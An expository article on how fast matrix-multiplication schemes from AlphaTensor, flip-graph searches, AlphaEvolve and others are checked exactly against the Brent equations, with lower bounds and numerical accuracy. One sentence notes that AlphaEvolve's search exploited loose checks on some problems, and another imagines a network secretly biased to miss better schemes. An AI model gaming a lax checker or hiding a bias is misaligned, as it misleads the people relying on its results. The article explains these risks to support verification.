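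For 4×4 matrices over ordinary numbers, AlphaTensor found many different schemes with 49 terms, but none with fewer. Previously, the only known 49-term schemes came from using Strassen's method twice. Fawzi and colleagues proved that at least 14,235 of the new schemes are not equivalent to one another or to Strassen's, meaning that no change of coordinates or rearrangement turns one into another. Their proof uses *invariants*, which are quantities that such changes do not affect, so two schemes with different invariants cannot be equivalent. One invariant comes from writing each list of 16 coefficients as a 4×4 matrix and recording its rank. Anyone can recompute the invariants from the published coefficients.

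Combining small schemes improved the results for more than 70 larger formats, with dimensions up to 12. For example, the multiplication count for a 5×8 matrix times an 8×10 matrix fell from 291 to 287. The new count matches Strassen's method applied to blocks, with the five rows of the first matrix split into three and two. Four of the seven block products then involve three rows and take 47 multiplications each, using a scheme that AlphaTensor found. The other three involve two rows and take 33 each, for a total of 4 × 47 + 3 × 33 = 287.

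AlphaTensor also found short schemes for multiplying small *skew-symmetric* matrices by a vector. In a skew-symmetric matrix, the entry in row i, column j is minus the entry in row j, column i. Fawzi and colleagues noticed a pattern in these schemes and worked out a general method that uses (n − 1)(n + 2)/2 multiplications for size n, about half as many as the best previous method for large n. Checking a decomposition confirms it for one size only, so they had to prove that the method works for every n.

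### What must be trusted and what need not be

At every point in TensorGame, the target equals the board plus the sum of the moves so far. This is true at the start, when the board is the target and there are no moves. Each move subtracts a rank-one tensor from the board and adds it to the sum, so the total stays the same. When the board reaches zero, the moves therefore sum to the target. This result is correct whether a trained network, a random number generator or someone trying to cheat chose the moves.

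Fawzi and colleagues repeated the search for 4×4 schemes over ordinary numbers, switching off one component of the system each time to see what happened without it.

| Version of AlphaTensor | Fewest multiplications found |
|---|---|
| Complete | 49 |
| Without changes of basis | 58 |
| Without learning from its own games | 60 |
| Without synthetic examples | 64 |

The weakest version only matched the ordinary method, at 64 multiplications. Weakening the searcher made the schemes longer, but they were still correct. Similarly, the redundant training examples that Sun and Li found could slow the search or lead it to worse schemes, but a wrong scheme would still fail the test.

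Similarly, a deliberate fault in the network could not get a wrong scheme past the check, but it could keep the search from finding a better one. Suppose someone trained the network to avoid good moves whenever a 47-term scheme was within reach. Its users would get a correct 49-term scheme, and the check would not reveal that they had missed a shorter one. A hidden bias could also steer the search towards correct schemes with some other drawback, such as poor numerical accuracy.

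Anyone who accepts a scheme because the game reached zero is still trusting three parts of the code that runs the game.

The first is the stored target. If one of the eight ones in the 2×2 tensor were missing, the player would be searching for a way to compute a different operation. Fawzi and colleagues used this altered tensor in a separate experiment, and its rank is 6. A player could therefore finish the game in six moves and appear to have beaten Strassen's method, which is impossible with the full 2×2 tensor.

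A game won modulo 2 must also not be counted as a win in ordinary arithmetic. Computers can introduce modular arithmetic by accident. An 8-bit integer wraps around at 256, so a program that kept the board in 8-bit integers would store a residual of 256 as zero. With coefficients between −2 and 2, each move changes an entry by at most 8, so 125 moves change it by at most 1,000. A change that large can overflow an 8-bit integer but fits easily in 16 bits.

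Finally, an error could enter when the program converts a scheme back from a changed basis. Even if the game correctly decomposed the transformed tensor, a bug in the multiplication by M⁻¹ would produce a wrong scheme for the original. Another conversion step in AlphaTensor carries no such risk. Before consulting the network, the program shuffles the board's coordinates and flips some signs, and it then reverses these changes in the network's suggestions. A mistake there would only produce a strange suggestion, because the game would still subtract the move played and the board would show the true residual.

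Someone who checks the final table of coefficients against the Brent equations with an independent program does not have to trust any of DeepMind's code, because the table will fail the check if the conversion went wrong. They only have to trust their own short checker and the computer it runs on.

### Rewarding speed

A scheme's speed on a real computer depends on additions, memory access and the compiler as well as the number of multiplications. In a second set of experiments, Fawzi and colleagues added a reward for measured running time. They looked for schemes that multiply 8,192×8,192 matrices by cutting each into 16 blocks, and timed the schemes on an Nvidia V100 GPU and a Google TPU v2.

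The system timed a scheme only after the board had reached zero, so a fast but wrong scheme could not earn the reward. To calculate the reward, the system divided the running time of Strassen's method, applied twice, by that of the new scheme, then multiplied this ratio by five and subtracted a constant. Raising the ratio by 0.2 therefore increased the reward by as much as saving one multiplication.

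The resulting schemes were faster than both the standard method and Strassen's. The percentages below are speedups over the standard method on the same chip.

| Matrix size | Strassen's, GPU | AlphaTensor's, GPU | Strassen's, TPU | AlphaTensor's, TPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 4.3% | 8.5% | 6.6% | 10.3% |
| 14,336 | 16.1% | 19.6% | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| 20,480 | 21.3% | 23.9% | 8.4% | 13.9% |

*Discovering novel algorithms with AlphaTensor* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022), DeepMind's announcement, summarised the speed gains as 10–20%. Much of that comes from Strassen's idea, and AlphaTensor itself adds a few percentage points. Its schemes use as many block multiplications as Strassen's method and more additions, but they run faster because the compiler can combine their operations more efficiently.

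These gains depend on the hardware. When Fawzi and colleagues ran each scheme on the chip it was not designed for, the improvements at size 8,192 fell to 2.8% and 4.4%. The figures also leave out the time needed to move data to and from the chip, cut the matrices into blocks and reassemble the result. The researchers said they left this out because a user usually performs many operations on the same data, and a carefully written program could make the cutting take almost no time.

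Timing is noisy even on one kind of chip. With standard timing practice, the team's estimates of how much faster one scheme was than Strassen's ranged from 4% to 11.6%, mainly because GPUs change their clock speed while running. A search that picks the best of many noisy measurements tends to pick lucky ones. To reduce this problem, the team timed Strassen's method alongside each new scheme and used the ratio of the two times. They also tested the most promising schemes on up to 17 machines and took the median. For the published figures, they fixed the GPU's clock speed and took the median of 200 runs.

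With these precautions the measurements are good evidence, but unlike the Brent equations they are not a proof. Each timing applies to one program on one type of chip with one compiler, and a new compiler could reverse the ranking. Nobody can confirm a speed-up from the table of coefficients without running the program.

### What DeepMind published

DeepMind put the schemes online for anyone to download. The repository's description, reproduced by the software index ecosyste.ms, lists one file of schemes for ordinary arithmetic and another for arithmetic modulo 2, with a notebook that shows how to load them. It also lists 14,236 of the 4×4 schemes, one more than the paper's count, with code to check that they all differ. Another script measures running times and requires a V100 GPU.

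The repository does not include the code that trained AlphaTensor. The paper describes the network in pseudocode, and Sun and Li found the system very hard to reproduce from the published account because it relies on many technical tricks. Their version ran for about 40 hours per experiment on a single graphics card. The one scheme they print multiplies 2×2 matrices with eight multiplications, the same number as the ordinary method. An outsider would struggle to confirm the 47-term scheme by repeating the search, but anyone can check the published coefficients.

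Other researchers could also build on the schemes without access to AlphaTensor. In the same month as the AlphaTensor paper, Kauers and Moosbauer (2022) applied a series of transformations to the published 96-term scheme for 5×5 matrices modulo 2 and removed one more multiplication (*The FBHHRBNRSSSHK-Algorithm for Multiplication in Z_2^{5×5}*).

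## Do later searches keep the exact check?

Since AlphaTensor, people have found better schemes in three main ways. Some searches step from one correct scheme to another, some approximate a scheme with real numbers and then round, and some solve the problem modulo 2 and extend the answer to ordinary numbers. All three produce a table of coefficients that anyone can check against the Brent equations. The check matters most after rounding, because a numerical search can get arbitrarily close to satisfying the equations even when no exact scheme of that size exists.

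### Flip graphs

*Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication* (Kauers and Moosbauer, 2022) described the method that had reduced the number of multiplications for 5×5 matrices modulo 2 from AlphaTensor's 96 to 95. The method starts from a correct scheme, such as the ordinary way of multiplying matrices, and makes small changes that each keep it correct. Each point in the *flip graph* is a correct scheme, and a link joins two schemes if one small change turns one into the other. The search is a random walk along these links.

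A *flip* needs two terms that share a factor. With ⊗ for the outer product, it uses the identity

u⊗v⊗w + u⊗v′⊗w′ = u⊗(v + v′)⊗w + u⊗v′⊗(w′ − w)

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives the two terms on the left, plus u⊗v′⊗w, minus u⊗v′⊗w. The last two cancel.

In the ordinary method for 2×2 matrices, for example, the products a₁₁b₁₁ and a₁₁b₁₂ share the factor a₁₁. A flip replaces a₁₁b₁₁ with p = a₁₁(b₁₁ + b₁₂), keeps a₁₁b₁₂ as q, and subtracts q wherever p is used. The top left entry becomes c₁₁ = p − q + a₁₂b₂₁, which still equals a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁. With the matrices used earlier, p = 11 and q = 6, so c₁₁ = 11 − 6 + 14 = 19, as before.

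A flip leaves the number of multiplications unchanged, while a *reduction* lowers it by one. The simplest reduction merges two terms that share two factors, using the identity u⊗v⊗w + u⊗v⊗w′ = u⊗v⊗(w + w′). A scheme with two such terms computes the same product twice. A reduction can also involve more terms. If a scheme computes a₁₁b₁₁, a₁₁b₁₂ and a₁₁(b₁₁ + b₁₂), the last product is the sum of the other two and needs no separate multiplication. Reductions are much rarer than flips, so a walk may make many flips before it reaches one.

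A walk can also get stuck. No two terms in Strassen's scheme share a factor, so it has no flips at all. A *plus* move gets out of such dead ends by turning two terms into three:

u⊗v⊗w + u′⊗v′⊗w′ = u⊗(v + v′)⊗w + u′⊗v′⊗(w′ − w) + (u′ − u)⊗v′⊗w

A plus move adds one multiplication, but the new terms share factors, so flips become possible again, and later reductions may remove the extra multiplication. According to *Faster Algorithms for Structured Matrix Multiplication via Flip Graph Search* (2025), flips, reductions and plus moves can together turn any correct scheme into any other. A search may still take far too long to find a particular scheme.

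In TensorGame, the residual reaches zero only if the player wins. In a flip graph search, it starts at zero and stays there after every move, so a search that stops early still leaves a correct scheme. The identities guarantee that the moves are correct, but not that the code implements them correctly. A plus typed for a minus would produce many wrong schemes, so the final check is still worth running.

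Flips are also very fast. The program in *Fast Matrix Multiplication in Small Formats* packs a list of coefficients into the bits of one or two machine integers, so a move takes only a few instructions. Running on computers from a laptop to a 96-core server, it lowered the best known number of multiplications for 79 formats. One of its new schemes multiplies a 4×4 matrix by a 4×10 matrix with 115 multiplications, where the ordinary method needs 160. The program can also work directly in ordinary arithmetic with coefficients −1, 0 and 1, skipping any move that would produce another number. A scheme found that way holds in every ring without conversion.

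### Rounding, and why a tiny error is not a proof

A numerical search treats the coefficients as real or complex numbers and adjusts them to shrink the residual. *Gradient descent* moves all the coefficients at once in the direction that reduces the residual fastest. *Alternating least squares* uses the fact that the Brent equations become linear when two of the three sets of lists are held fixed. The computer solves for the best w, then the best u, then the best v, and repeats. Perminov combined the two methods to find most of his 3×3 schemes. In AlphaEvolve, language models write and revise programs, and an evolutionary procedure keeps the best ones. AlphaEvolve also rounded the results of numerical optimisation to get exact coefficients.

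Rounding works only if the search ends near recognisable numbers, which there is no reason to expect by default. Changing the basis of a correct scheme gives another correct scheme, so any scheme with recognisable coefficients can be turned into infinitely many others with coefficients like 0.7316. Perminov's program therefore adds penalties that pull the coefficients towards 0, ±½, ±1 and ±2.

Sometimes there is no exact solution to round to, even though the error keeps falling. Let x = (1, 0) and y = (0, 1), and consider the tensor

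T = x⊗x⊗y + x⊗y⊗x + y⊗x⊗x

This is a 2×2×2 table with three ones and five zeros. For any small positive number ε, the following two terms come close to it:

(1/ε)(x + εy)⊗(x + εy)⊗(x + εy) − (1/ε) x⊗x⊗x = T + ε(x⊗y⊗y + y⊗x⊗y + y⊗y⊗x) + ε² y⊗y⊗y

With ε = 0.001, no entry is wrong by more than 0.001, and we can make the error as small as we like by shrinking ε. But the two terms then have coefficients of 1,000 and −1,000, so they almost cancel, and the coefficients grow in size as ε shrinks.

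No sum of two terms equals T exactly. To see why, we can split the table by its last coordinate into two layers, the matrix P with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) and the matrix Q with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). For any numbers s and t, the matrix sP + tQ has rows (t, s) and (s, 0), so its determinant is −s².

1. If T were a sum of two rank-one tensors, both layers would be combinations of the same two rank-one matrices, M and N. We could write P = αM + γN and Q = βM + δN.
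2. Then sP + tQ = (αs + βt)M + (γs + δt)N. Since M and N both have determinant zero, the determinant of this combination is a constant times (αs + βt)(γs + δt).
3. That product can equal −s² for every s and t only if neither bracket contains t, so β and δ are both zero. But then Q would be zero, and it contains a 1.

The rank of T is therefore 3. Its *border rank*, the smallest number of terms that can approximate it arbitrarily closely, is 2. The coefficients have to grow as the error goes to zero, because if the terms stayed bounded, some sequence of the approximations would converge to an exact two-term decomposition, which doesn't exist.

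Matrix multiplication has the same problem. Andreini, Bernardi and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Learning of Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms*, point out that 20 terms can approximate the 3×3 tensor as closely as desired, while the best known exact scheme has 23. A tiny error with 20, 21 or 22 terms is therefore not evidence that an exact scheme of that length exists. In their own search, the relative error with 22 terms fell to 4.5 × 10⁻⁶, but the total size of the terms rose to about 630,000. With 23 terms, the error reached 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁶, about the limit of standard floating-point arithmetic, and the total size was only about 76. The 23-term result appears to be a rounded version of an exact scheme, but confirming this requires finding exact coefficients that pass the check.

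*Exploiting the Structure in Tensor Decompositions for Matrix Multiplication* recounts how approximate schemes have helped to lower the bound on ω since 1979, although in practice they tend to need unreasonable precision or have enormous overheads. But a small error does not show that a scheme is exact. A checker that tolerated errors of one in a million would accept an approximate 20-term scheme for 3×3 matrices, and an automated search rewarded for passing the check would tend to find such schemes, just as AlphaEvolve's search exploited loose checks on some other problems.

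Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor*, an open challenge to find a 47-term scheme over the complex numbers, keeps the check exact by rejecting decimals. An entrant must write 1/2 instead of 0.5. To give exact coefficients that are not fractions, the entrant supplies a polynomial and writes each coefficient in terms of a symbol t, which stands for one of the polynomial's roots. If the polynomial is t² + 1, the checker replaces t² with −1 wherever it appears, so t behaves like the imaginary unit i. If the polynomial is t² − 2, t behaves like √2.

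### Lifting from arithmetic modulo 2

Many flip graph searches run modulo 2, where 1 and −1 are equal. In *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication*, the method found improvements only modulo 2. After the search, Hensel lifting, described earlier, corrects the coefficients so that the residual is divisible by 4, then by 8, and so on.

The linear equations in each round usually have many solutions, and the choice affects how simple the final coefficients are. *Fast Matrix Multiplication in Small Formats* first looks for a solution that keeps every 0 and turns each 1 into 1 or 3 modulo 4, where 3 stands for −1. If it finds one, the scheme may need only the coefficients −1, 0 and 1. Otherwise, the program drops the restriction and continues to higher powers of 2.

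At the end, the program guesses which ordinary number each remainder stands for. A remainder of 43 modulo 128 could stand for 43 or, because 3 × 43 = 129 leaves a remainder of 1, for ⅓. The program chooses ⅓ because it is the simpler number. A guess can be wrong, and a residual divisible by 128 need not be zero, so the result must still pass the Brent equations in exact arithmetic. Since ½ has no counterpart modulo a power of 2, schemes with halves need another method, such as a numerical search or lifting from arithmetic modulo 3.

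Nobody has managed to lift a 47-term scheme for 4×4 matrices. Fawzi and colleagues had shown only that changing signs could not repair theirs. Kauers and Moosbauer collected more than 100,000 schemes with 47 terms modulo 2 and found that none of them lifts even to arithmetic modulo 4. This result is stronger because any scheme whose coefficients are whole numbers or fractions with odd denominators has a version modulo 4, so none of the schemes they collected can be the modulo 2 version of such a scheme. A 47-term scheme for ordinary numbers could still exist if it corresponds to a modulo 2 scheme that nobody has found, or if its coefficients include fractions with even denominators, such as 1/2.

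Lifting has worked better elsewhere. *Flip Graphs with Symmetry and New Matrix Multiplication Schemes* (2025) restricts the search to schemes that stay the same when u, v and w trade places in a cycle, and suggests that such schemes lift much more often than others. Awkward fractions in a lifted scheme may come from the search rather than the format. For a 3×4 matrix times a 4×8 matrix, *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* reported a scheme that needed denominators with twelve different prime factors. *Fast Matrix Multiplication in Small Formats* later reported a 73-term scheme with whole-number coefficients for the same format.

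### 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications

In 2025, AlphaEvolve found a scheme with complex coefficients that multiplies 4×4 matrices using 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method applied twice. Epoch AI calls it the first 48-multiplication scheme over the complex numbers, but *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026) mentions an earlier announcement of a similar one. AlphaEvolve also improved schemes for other matrix sizes. *New 4x4 algorithm found*, a thread on the Julia programming language forum, notes that it saved three multiplications for a 4×5 matrix times a 5×6 matrix.

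The complex scheme also gives exact answers for real matrices, but it no longer saves multiplications. Its intermediate steps multiply complex numbers, and each of those products takes at least three real multiplications.

A month later, the same three mathematicians removed the complex numbers. In *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025), they found a change of coordinates that turns all of AlphaEvolve's coefficients into fractions. They did the same for its 63-term scheme for multiplying a 3×4 matrix by a 4×7 matrix, where the previous record was 66. They chose these changes of coordinates for the two particular schemes. *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* (2026) gives a general algorithm that recovers both results. It decides whether any change of coordinates can make a given complex scheme rational and, if so,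 constructs the rational version.

The 2025 paper describes the 48-term scheme as valid over any ring except those of characteristic 2. The 2026 papers give the condition as "any ring containing an inverse of 2", which is more accurate because the coefficients include halves. The integers modulo 4, for instance, have characteristic 4, but 2 has no inverse there, so the scheme can't be used, though Strassen's method with 49 multiplications still works.

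Later versions keep the 48 multiplications but improve accuracy or reduce the number of other operations. The July 2026 version by Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic loses less accuracy to rounding in floating-point arithmetic. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4×4×4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (Dumas, Pernet and colleagues, 2026) cuts the number of other operations, such as additions and halvings, from 315 to 204. This reduction matters because the exponent is only slightly lower than Strassen's, 2.7925 against 2.8074. If both methods recurse down to single numbers, the leading terms of their operation counts suggest that the 315-operation version overtakes the best 49-multiplication version of Strassen's method only at matrix sizes around 4 × 10¹⁸. With 204 operations, the crossover falls to about 24 million. A matrix of that size has nearly 600 trillion entries, so only the largest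 supercomputers could hold one. A further variant that first converts the matrices to another basis does better.

The table lists the fewest multiplications known, as of late 2026, to be enough for multiplying two square matrices of each size. The figures for 5×5 and 6×6 matrices come from *Exploiting the Structure in Tensor Decompositions for Matrix Multiplication*.

| Matrices | Ordinary method | Fewest known |
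|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 8 | 7 |
| 3×3 | 27 | 23 |
| 4×4 | 64 | 48 (47 modulo 2) |
| 5×5 | 125 | 93 |
| 6×6 | 216 | 153 |

### A 3×3 scheme with 55 additions

For 3×3 matrices, the number of multiplications has stood at 23 since 1976, but the number of additions has fallen from 98 in Laderman's original scheme to 55 in July 2026. AI systems did much of the work in both papers that reached 55. Sidebottom (2026) worked with Anthropic's Claude on *A 55-Addition Rank-23 Scheme for 3×3 Matrix Multiplication via Exact Two-Sided Minimization* and archived the result on July 7. Later that month, Karunaratne and Idamekorala (2026) independently reached the same number in *55 Additions Suffice for 3×3 Matrix Multiplication at Rank 23*, using AI agents that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

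Both looked for a shorter program for a 23-term scheme that Perminov had published with a 58-addition program. The new program uses 13 additions to form the left factors, 14 to form the right factors and 28 to combine the products into the nine entries of C.

The last stage is the hardest to shorten, because it has 23 inputs. Both teams avoided this problem with the *transposition principle*. If a program uses only additions, running it backwards, with every addition turned into a copy and every copy into an addition, computes the transposed operation. For example, computing y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₂ + x₃ takes two additions. The reversed program has inputs y₁ and y₂ and outputs y₁, y₁ + y₂ and y₂, so it takes one addition. In general, reversing a program with n inputs, m outputs and L additions gives one with L + m − n additions. The teams could therefore write a program for an easier problem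 with 9 inputs and 23 outputs, which took 14 additions, and reverse it to get one with 14 + 23 − 9 = 28.

Karunaratne and Idamekorala report that the project began as a search for a 22-term scheme. A human researcher redirected it towards counting additions and set the limits on time and computing. They say the main agent then picked out Perminov's scheme, found the shorter programs, applied the transposition principle, and wrote the checking programs and the first draft of the paper.

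Readers can check the result without trusting any of that work. The paper prints the whole program and the complete table of coefficients, all of them −1, 0 or 1. It comes with four checking programs, three in Python and one in JavaScript, and each confirms all 729 Brent equations over the integers. One of them shares no code with the search. AI agents also wrote the checkers, so all four could share the same misunderstanding, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than four checks by unconnected people. But anyone can copy the printed table into the short checker given earlier. Readers can also confirm parts of the program by eye, such as its formula for c₃₂, a₃₂b₂₂ + a₃₁b₁₂ + a₃₃b₃₂, which is the ordinary rule.

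To verify the number of additions, a reader has to count them in the printed program and check that the program computes the same combinations as the table, because the Brent equations don't cover that number. The published checkers also do this. Sidebottom's version comes with a Lean proof that the program itself returns AB over any ring.

Sidebottom also searched the 17,376 schemes collected by Heule and colleagues and found that none can get below 55 additions. In November 2026, Perminov still listed 55 as the record for matrices in their usual form. Schemes with 52 and 51 additions exist, but they work in a different basis, so a program has to convert the matrices first and convert the result back at the end.

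## What does a correct decomposition leave unproved?

Julian Laderman's 1976 scheme satisfies all 729 Brent equations, which proves that 23 multiplications are enough for 3×3 matrices, but not that 22 are too few. Proving that 22 are too few took another fifty years, and the proof covers only arithmetic modulo 2 and schemes with whole-number coefficients. Satisfying the Brent equations also doesn't show that a scheme is the best possible, that nobody had found it before, that it gives accurate results on a computer, or that a particular program implements it, though people often make these claims about verified schemes.

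### Optimality

A scheme with R terms gives an *upper bound* on the rank, because it shows that R terms are enough. A *lower bound* is a claim about every possible scheme, so no single scheme can prove it. Failing to find a shorter scheme is weak evidence that none exists. AlphaTensor found thousands of 49-term schemes for 4×4 matrices over ordinary numbers and none with fewer terms, yet 48-term schemes exist.

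Special inputs give simple lower bounds. Let A be the 3×3 identity matrix multiplied by an unknown number t. Then AB is tB, which has nine independent entries, so every correct scheme needs at least nine terms whose left factor is nonzero for this A. In 2003 Markus Bläser used much more elaborate arguments of this type to raise the bound to 19 over every field. The best known bounds on the rank then stayed at 19 and 23 for more than two decades, as *A Lower Bound of 21 for 3×3 Matrix Multiplication over F2* (2026) recounts. The gap is wider for 4×4 matrices, where MIPLIB, a library of test problems for optimisation software, gives a lower bound of 34 and the best scheme over ordinary numbers has 48 terms.

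Modulo 2, the lower bound for 3×3 matrices rose four times in 2026. It reached 20 in March, 21 in September and 22 in early October. Later that month Tomar (2026), in *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23*, closed the gap by showing that no 22-term scheme exists. The proof starts by supposing that there is one:

1. Modulo 2, the left factor of each term is one of only 511 nonzero 3×3 tables of 0s and 1s.
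2. Restrict A to matrices that make one chosen left factor zero. The remaining terms must still multiply every such A by B, and Tomar shows, building on earlier bounds, that this takes at least 21 products. So at most one of the 22 terms can vanish, which means that no two terms have the same left factor. Similar restrictions limit how many left factors can belong to larger families.
3. A computer lists every set of 22 left factors that respects these limits, counting sets as the same if one of 56,448 symmetries turns one into the other. This leaves 75,327,600 sets.
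4. For each set, an exhaustive search tries to find right factors and output coefficients that complete the scheme. It fails every time.

Tomar used AI tools to find and prove the results and to write the programs. The search programs output certificates, and Tomar proved in Lean that the programs checking those certificates are sound. In the first version, most of the checks ran as compiled code, so the proof also relied on Lean's compiler, its runtime and a C compiler. Tomar demonstrated the risk by compiling a toy checker, changing its definition without recompiling it, and getting Lean to accept a proof of a false statement. To prevent this in the actual proof, the scripts compare fingerprints of the compiled files. In the second version, Lean's kernel, the small program that checks finished proofs, ran every check.

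The first version took about 478,000 processor-hours. The second took about 530,000, or roughly 60 years on a single processor. The certificates for the first version took up about 13 terabytes, so Tomar deleted most of them after checking. The certificate for the upper bound, by contrast, is Laderman's table of 621 small numbers.

Tomar's method requires a finite number of possible left factors, so it does not extend to fractions or real numbers. For those, Perminov cites a lower bound of 21, valid over every field, that Andrey Ivanov posted in October 2026. That leaves 21 as the only possible number of terms that would beat Strassen's exponent.

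### The exponent

OpenAI's result that ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, equals 9/4 combines an upper bound from October 2026 with a lower bound from November.

The upper bound comes from a comparison with multiplying two polynomials of n coefficients each, which takes 2n − 1 products instead of the obvious n². The version of the proof in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) combines six such problems to show that n^(8ω/3) ≤ (2n − 1)⁶ for every n. Since the right-hand side is less than 64n⁶, 8ω/3 cannot exceed 6, so ω is at most 9/4. The lower bound is proved by contradiction, and Maier explains that the proof concerns networks that test whether all the words in a list are different. An algorithm with an exponent below 9/4 could be used to shrink these networks repeatedly, until they were smaller than a separate theorem allows.

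Other researchers could test the upper bound by building the algorithm it implies. Pass gave an explicit one, as did Shpilka (2026) in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. OpenAI had stated the result only for complex numbers, but *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* proves it over every field. *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026) adds that, with enough care, the same bound holds for schemes with whole-number coefficients.

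A lower bound doesn't provide anything to build or run, and the manuscript is 111 pages long and draws on companion papers, so much of the assurance comes from the Lean proof. The Lean theorem states that the exponent is exactly 9/4 over every field for programs made of additions, subtractions and multiplications. The manuscript's main theorem also allows division, which does not change the exponent over infinite fields, by Strassen's 1973 result mentioned earlier. But the Lean proof does not cover the manuscript's bound for matrices of a fixed size, that multiplying two n×n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. The auditing site Go Check Yourself (2026) reported on December 5, in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, that it had rebuilt the Lean proof and that two checkers, one written in C++ and one in Rust, accepted it.

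Knowing ω does little to settle the rank for small matrices. No scheme's exponent can be less than ω, so a scheme for n×n matrices needs at least n^(9/4) terms. That gives 12 terms for 3×3 matrices and 23 for 4×4, well below the lower bounds of 21 and 34 that mathematicians had obtained by other means.

### Novelty

DeepMind's announcement claimed only that AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication scheme for 4×4 matrices improved on the best method known "in this setting", according to *alphaevolve matrix multiplication discovery*, a web page about the headline. News reports often called the scheme the first improvement in 56 years, counting from Strassen's 1969 paper. The qualification matters because Abraham Waksman's 1970 method needs only 46 multiplications, though it assumes that the matrix entries commute (xy = yx) and that division by 2 is possible.

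An identity that Shmuel Winograd published in 1968 shows how commuting entries help. For 2×2 matrices it gives

c₁₁ = (a₁₁ + b₂₁)(a₁₂ + b₁₁) − a₁₁a₁₂ − b₂₁b₁₁

With the matrices used earlier, this gives 8 × 7 − 2 − 35 = 19, which is correct. The method saves multiplications by reusing products. The product a₁₁a₁₂ depends only on the first row of A, so it can be used for every entry in the first row of C, and b₂₁b₁₁ can likewise be used for every entry in the first column. For 4×4 matrices, each of the 16 output entries takes two products that combine entries of A and B, for a total of 32. The rows of A need another eight products and the columns of B another eight, which makes 48, the same number as AlphaEvolve's scheme.

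Waksman's method does not recurse because its first product, when multiplied out, contains the term b₂₁a₁₂ where the ordinary rule has a₁₂b₂₁. The two are equal for numbers but usually differ for blocks of a larger matrix. If the method worked on blocks, its 46 multiplications would give an exponent of about 2.76, lower than Strassen's. Instead, it can at most replace the last two rounds of Strassen's recursion, where the entries are single numbers. This saves 3 of every 49 multiplications, about 6%, and leaves the exponent unchanged.

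Even among schemes that can be applied recursively, "first in 56 years" needs more qualification. AlphaTensor had reached 47 multiplications modulo 2 in 2022. Over the complex numbers, Dumas and colleagues credit Igor Kaporin with announcing a similar 48-term result in a paper of November 2024, six months before AlphaEvolve's. They add that no rewriting can remove the complex numbers from Kaporin's scheme. AlphaEvolve's scheme can be rewritten with fractions, so there is a stronger case that it led to the first improvement on 49 for real matrices whose entries need not commute.

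To support a claim of novelty, someone has to search the literature, and sometimes other people's correspondence. In June 2026 Perminov found a 23-term scheme for 3×3 matrices with 138 nonzero coefficients, one fewer than the best scheme in the public collections, and emailed it to several researchers. In September a blog post presented a scheme that also had 138. The two use different coefficients, but the ranks of their factors, written as 3×3 matrices, follow the same pattern. They may be the same scheme in different coordinate systems, but Perminov did not check whether they are. Sidebottom calls the other team's 55-addition program a rediscovery, and the evidence is his own archive, which is dated three weeks earlier.

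### Numerical accuracy

A scheme that passes the exact check can still magnify the rounding errors of floating-point arithmetic, which most software uses.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, and let a₁₁ = 1, a₁₂ = 0, b₁₂ = 1 and b₂₂ = 10,000. The ordinary method gives c₁₂ = 1 × 1 + 0 × 10,000 = 1, which is correct. Strassen's method first computes m₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂). The difference is −9,999, which the computer rounds to −10,000. The method then computes m₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂ = 10,000 and adds it to m₃, which gives c₁₂ = 0. Standard double precision keeps about 16 digits, so the same failure occurs when b₂₂ is around 10¹⁷.

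For a recursive method, the theoretical limit on the rounding error grows by a fixed factor with each level of recursion. Dumas and colleagues calculated these factors for several schemes in July 2026. The table shows how much the limit grows each time the number of rows and columns quadruples. Quadrupling takes one level of recursion for a 4×4 scheme and two for a 2×2 scheme, so the 2×2 factors are squared.

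| Scheme | Multiplications for 4×4 | Growth, inputs measured by largest entry | Growth, inputs measured by root of sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strassen (1969) | 49 | 144 | 47 |
| Winograd's variant of Strassen | 49 | 324 | 64 |
| More accurate variant (2024) | 49 | 306 | 36 |
| First version with fractions (2025) | 48 | 288 | 38 |
| More accurate version (July 2026) | 48 | 148 | 25 |

The two columns measure the size of a matrix differently, so figures can only be compared within a column. If the size is the largest entry, Strassen's original method still has the best guarantee, and the newest 48-term scheme's is nearly as good. If the size is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, the newest scheme has the best guarantee. In tests on random matrices with normally distributed entries, the methods ranked as in the last column, and the July 2026 scheme was almost always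 the most accurate. These tests are good evidence for matrices of that kind, but the order could differ for matrices with very uneven entries.

The two 48-term schemes in the table are equivalent, because a change of coordinates turns one into the other. Both pass the exact check, but by the first measure, the theoretical limit on rounding error grows almost twice as fast for one as for the other. This difference disappears in arithmetic without rounding, such as calculations modulo a prime.

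### From a scheme to working code

Errors can enter when someone writes a scheme to a file. As part of his proof, Tomar tested 64,159 files from a collection of 23-term schemes that Manuel Kauers made available. Of these, 1,920 (3%) were not correct decompositions modulo 2. Changing one factor of one product repaired each of them. The check catches such errors easily, but only if someone runs it on the file they will use.

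A program can also give wrong answers when the file is correct. One step in the program Dumas and colleagues print for their July 2026 scheme computes (b₂₃ − b₁₃ − b₃₃ − b₄₃)/2. If b₂₃ is 1 and the other three entries are 0, the result should be ½. Halving is normally exact in floating-point arithmetic, but a program that stores whole numbers will usually drop the remainder and continue with 0. The final answer can then be wrong even though A, B and AB contain only whole numbers. A programmer who copies the formulas may overlook the earlier condition that 2 must have an inverse.

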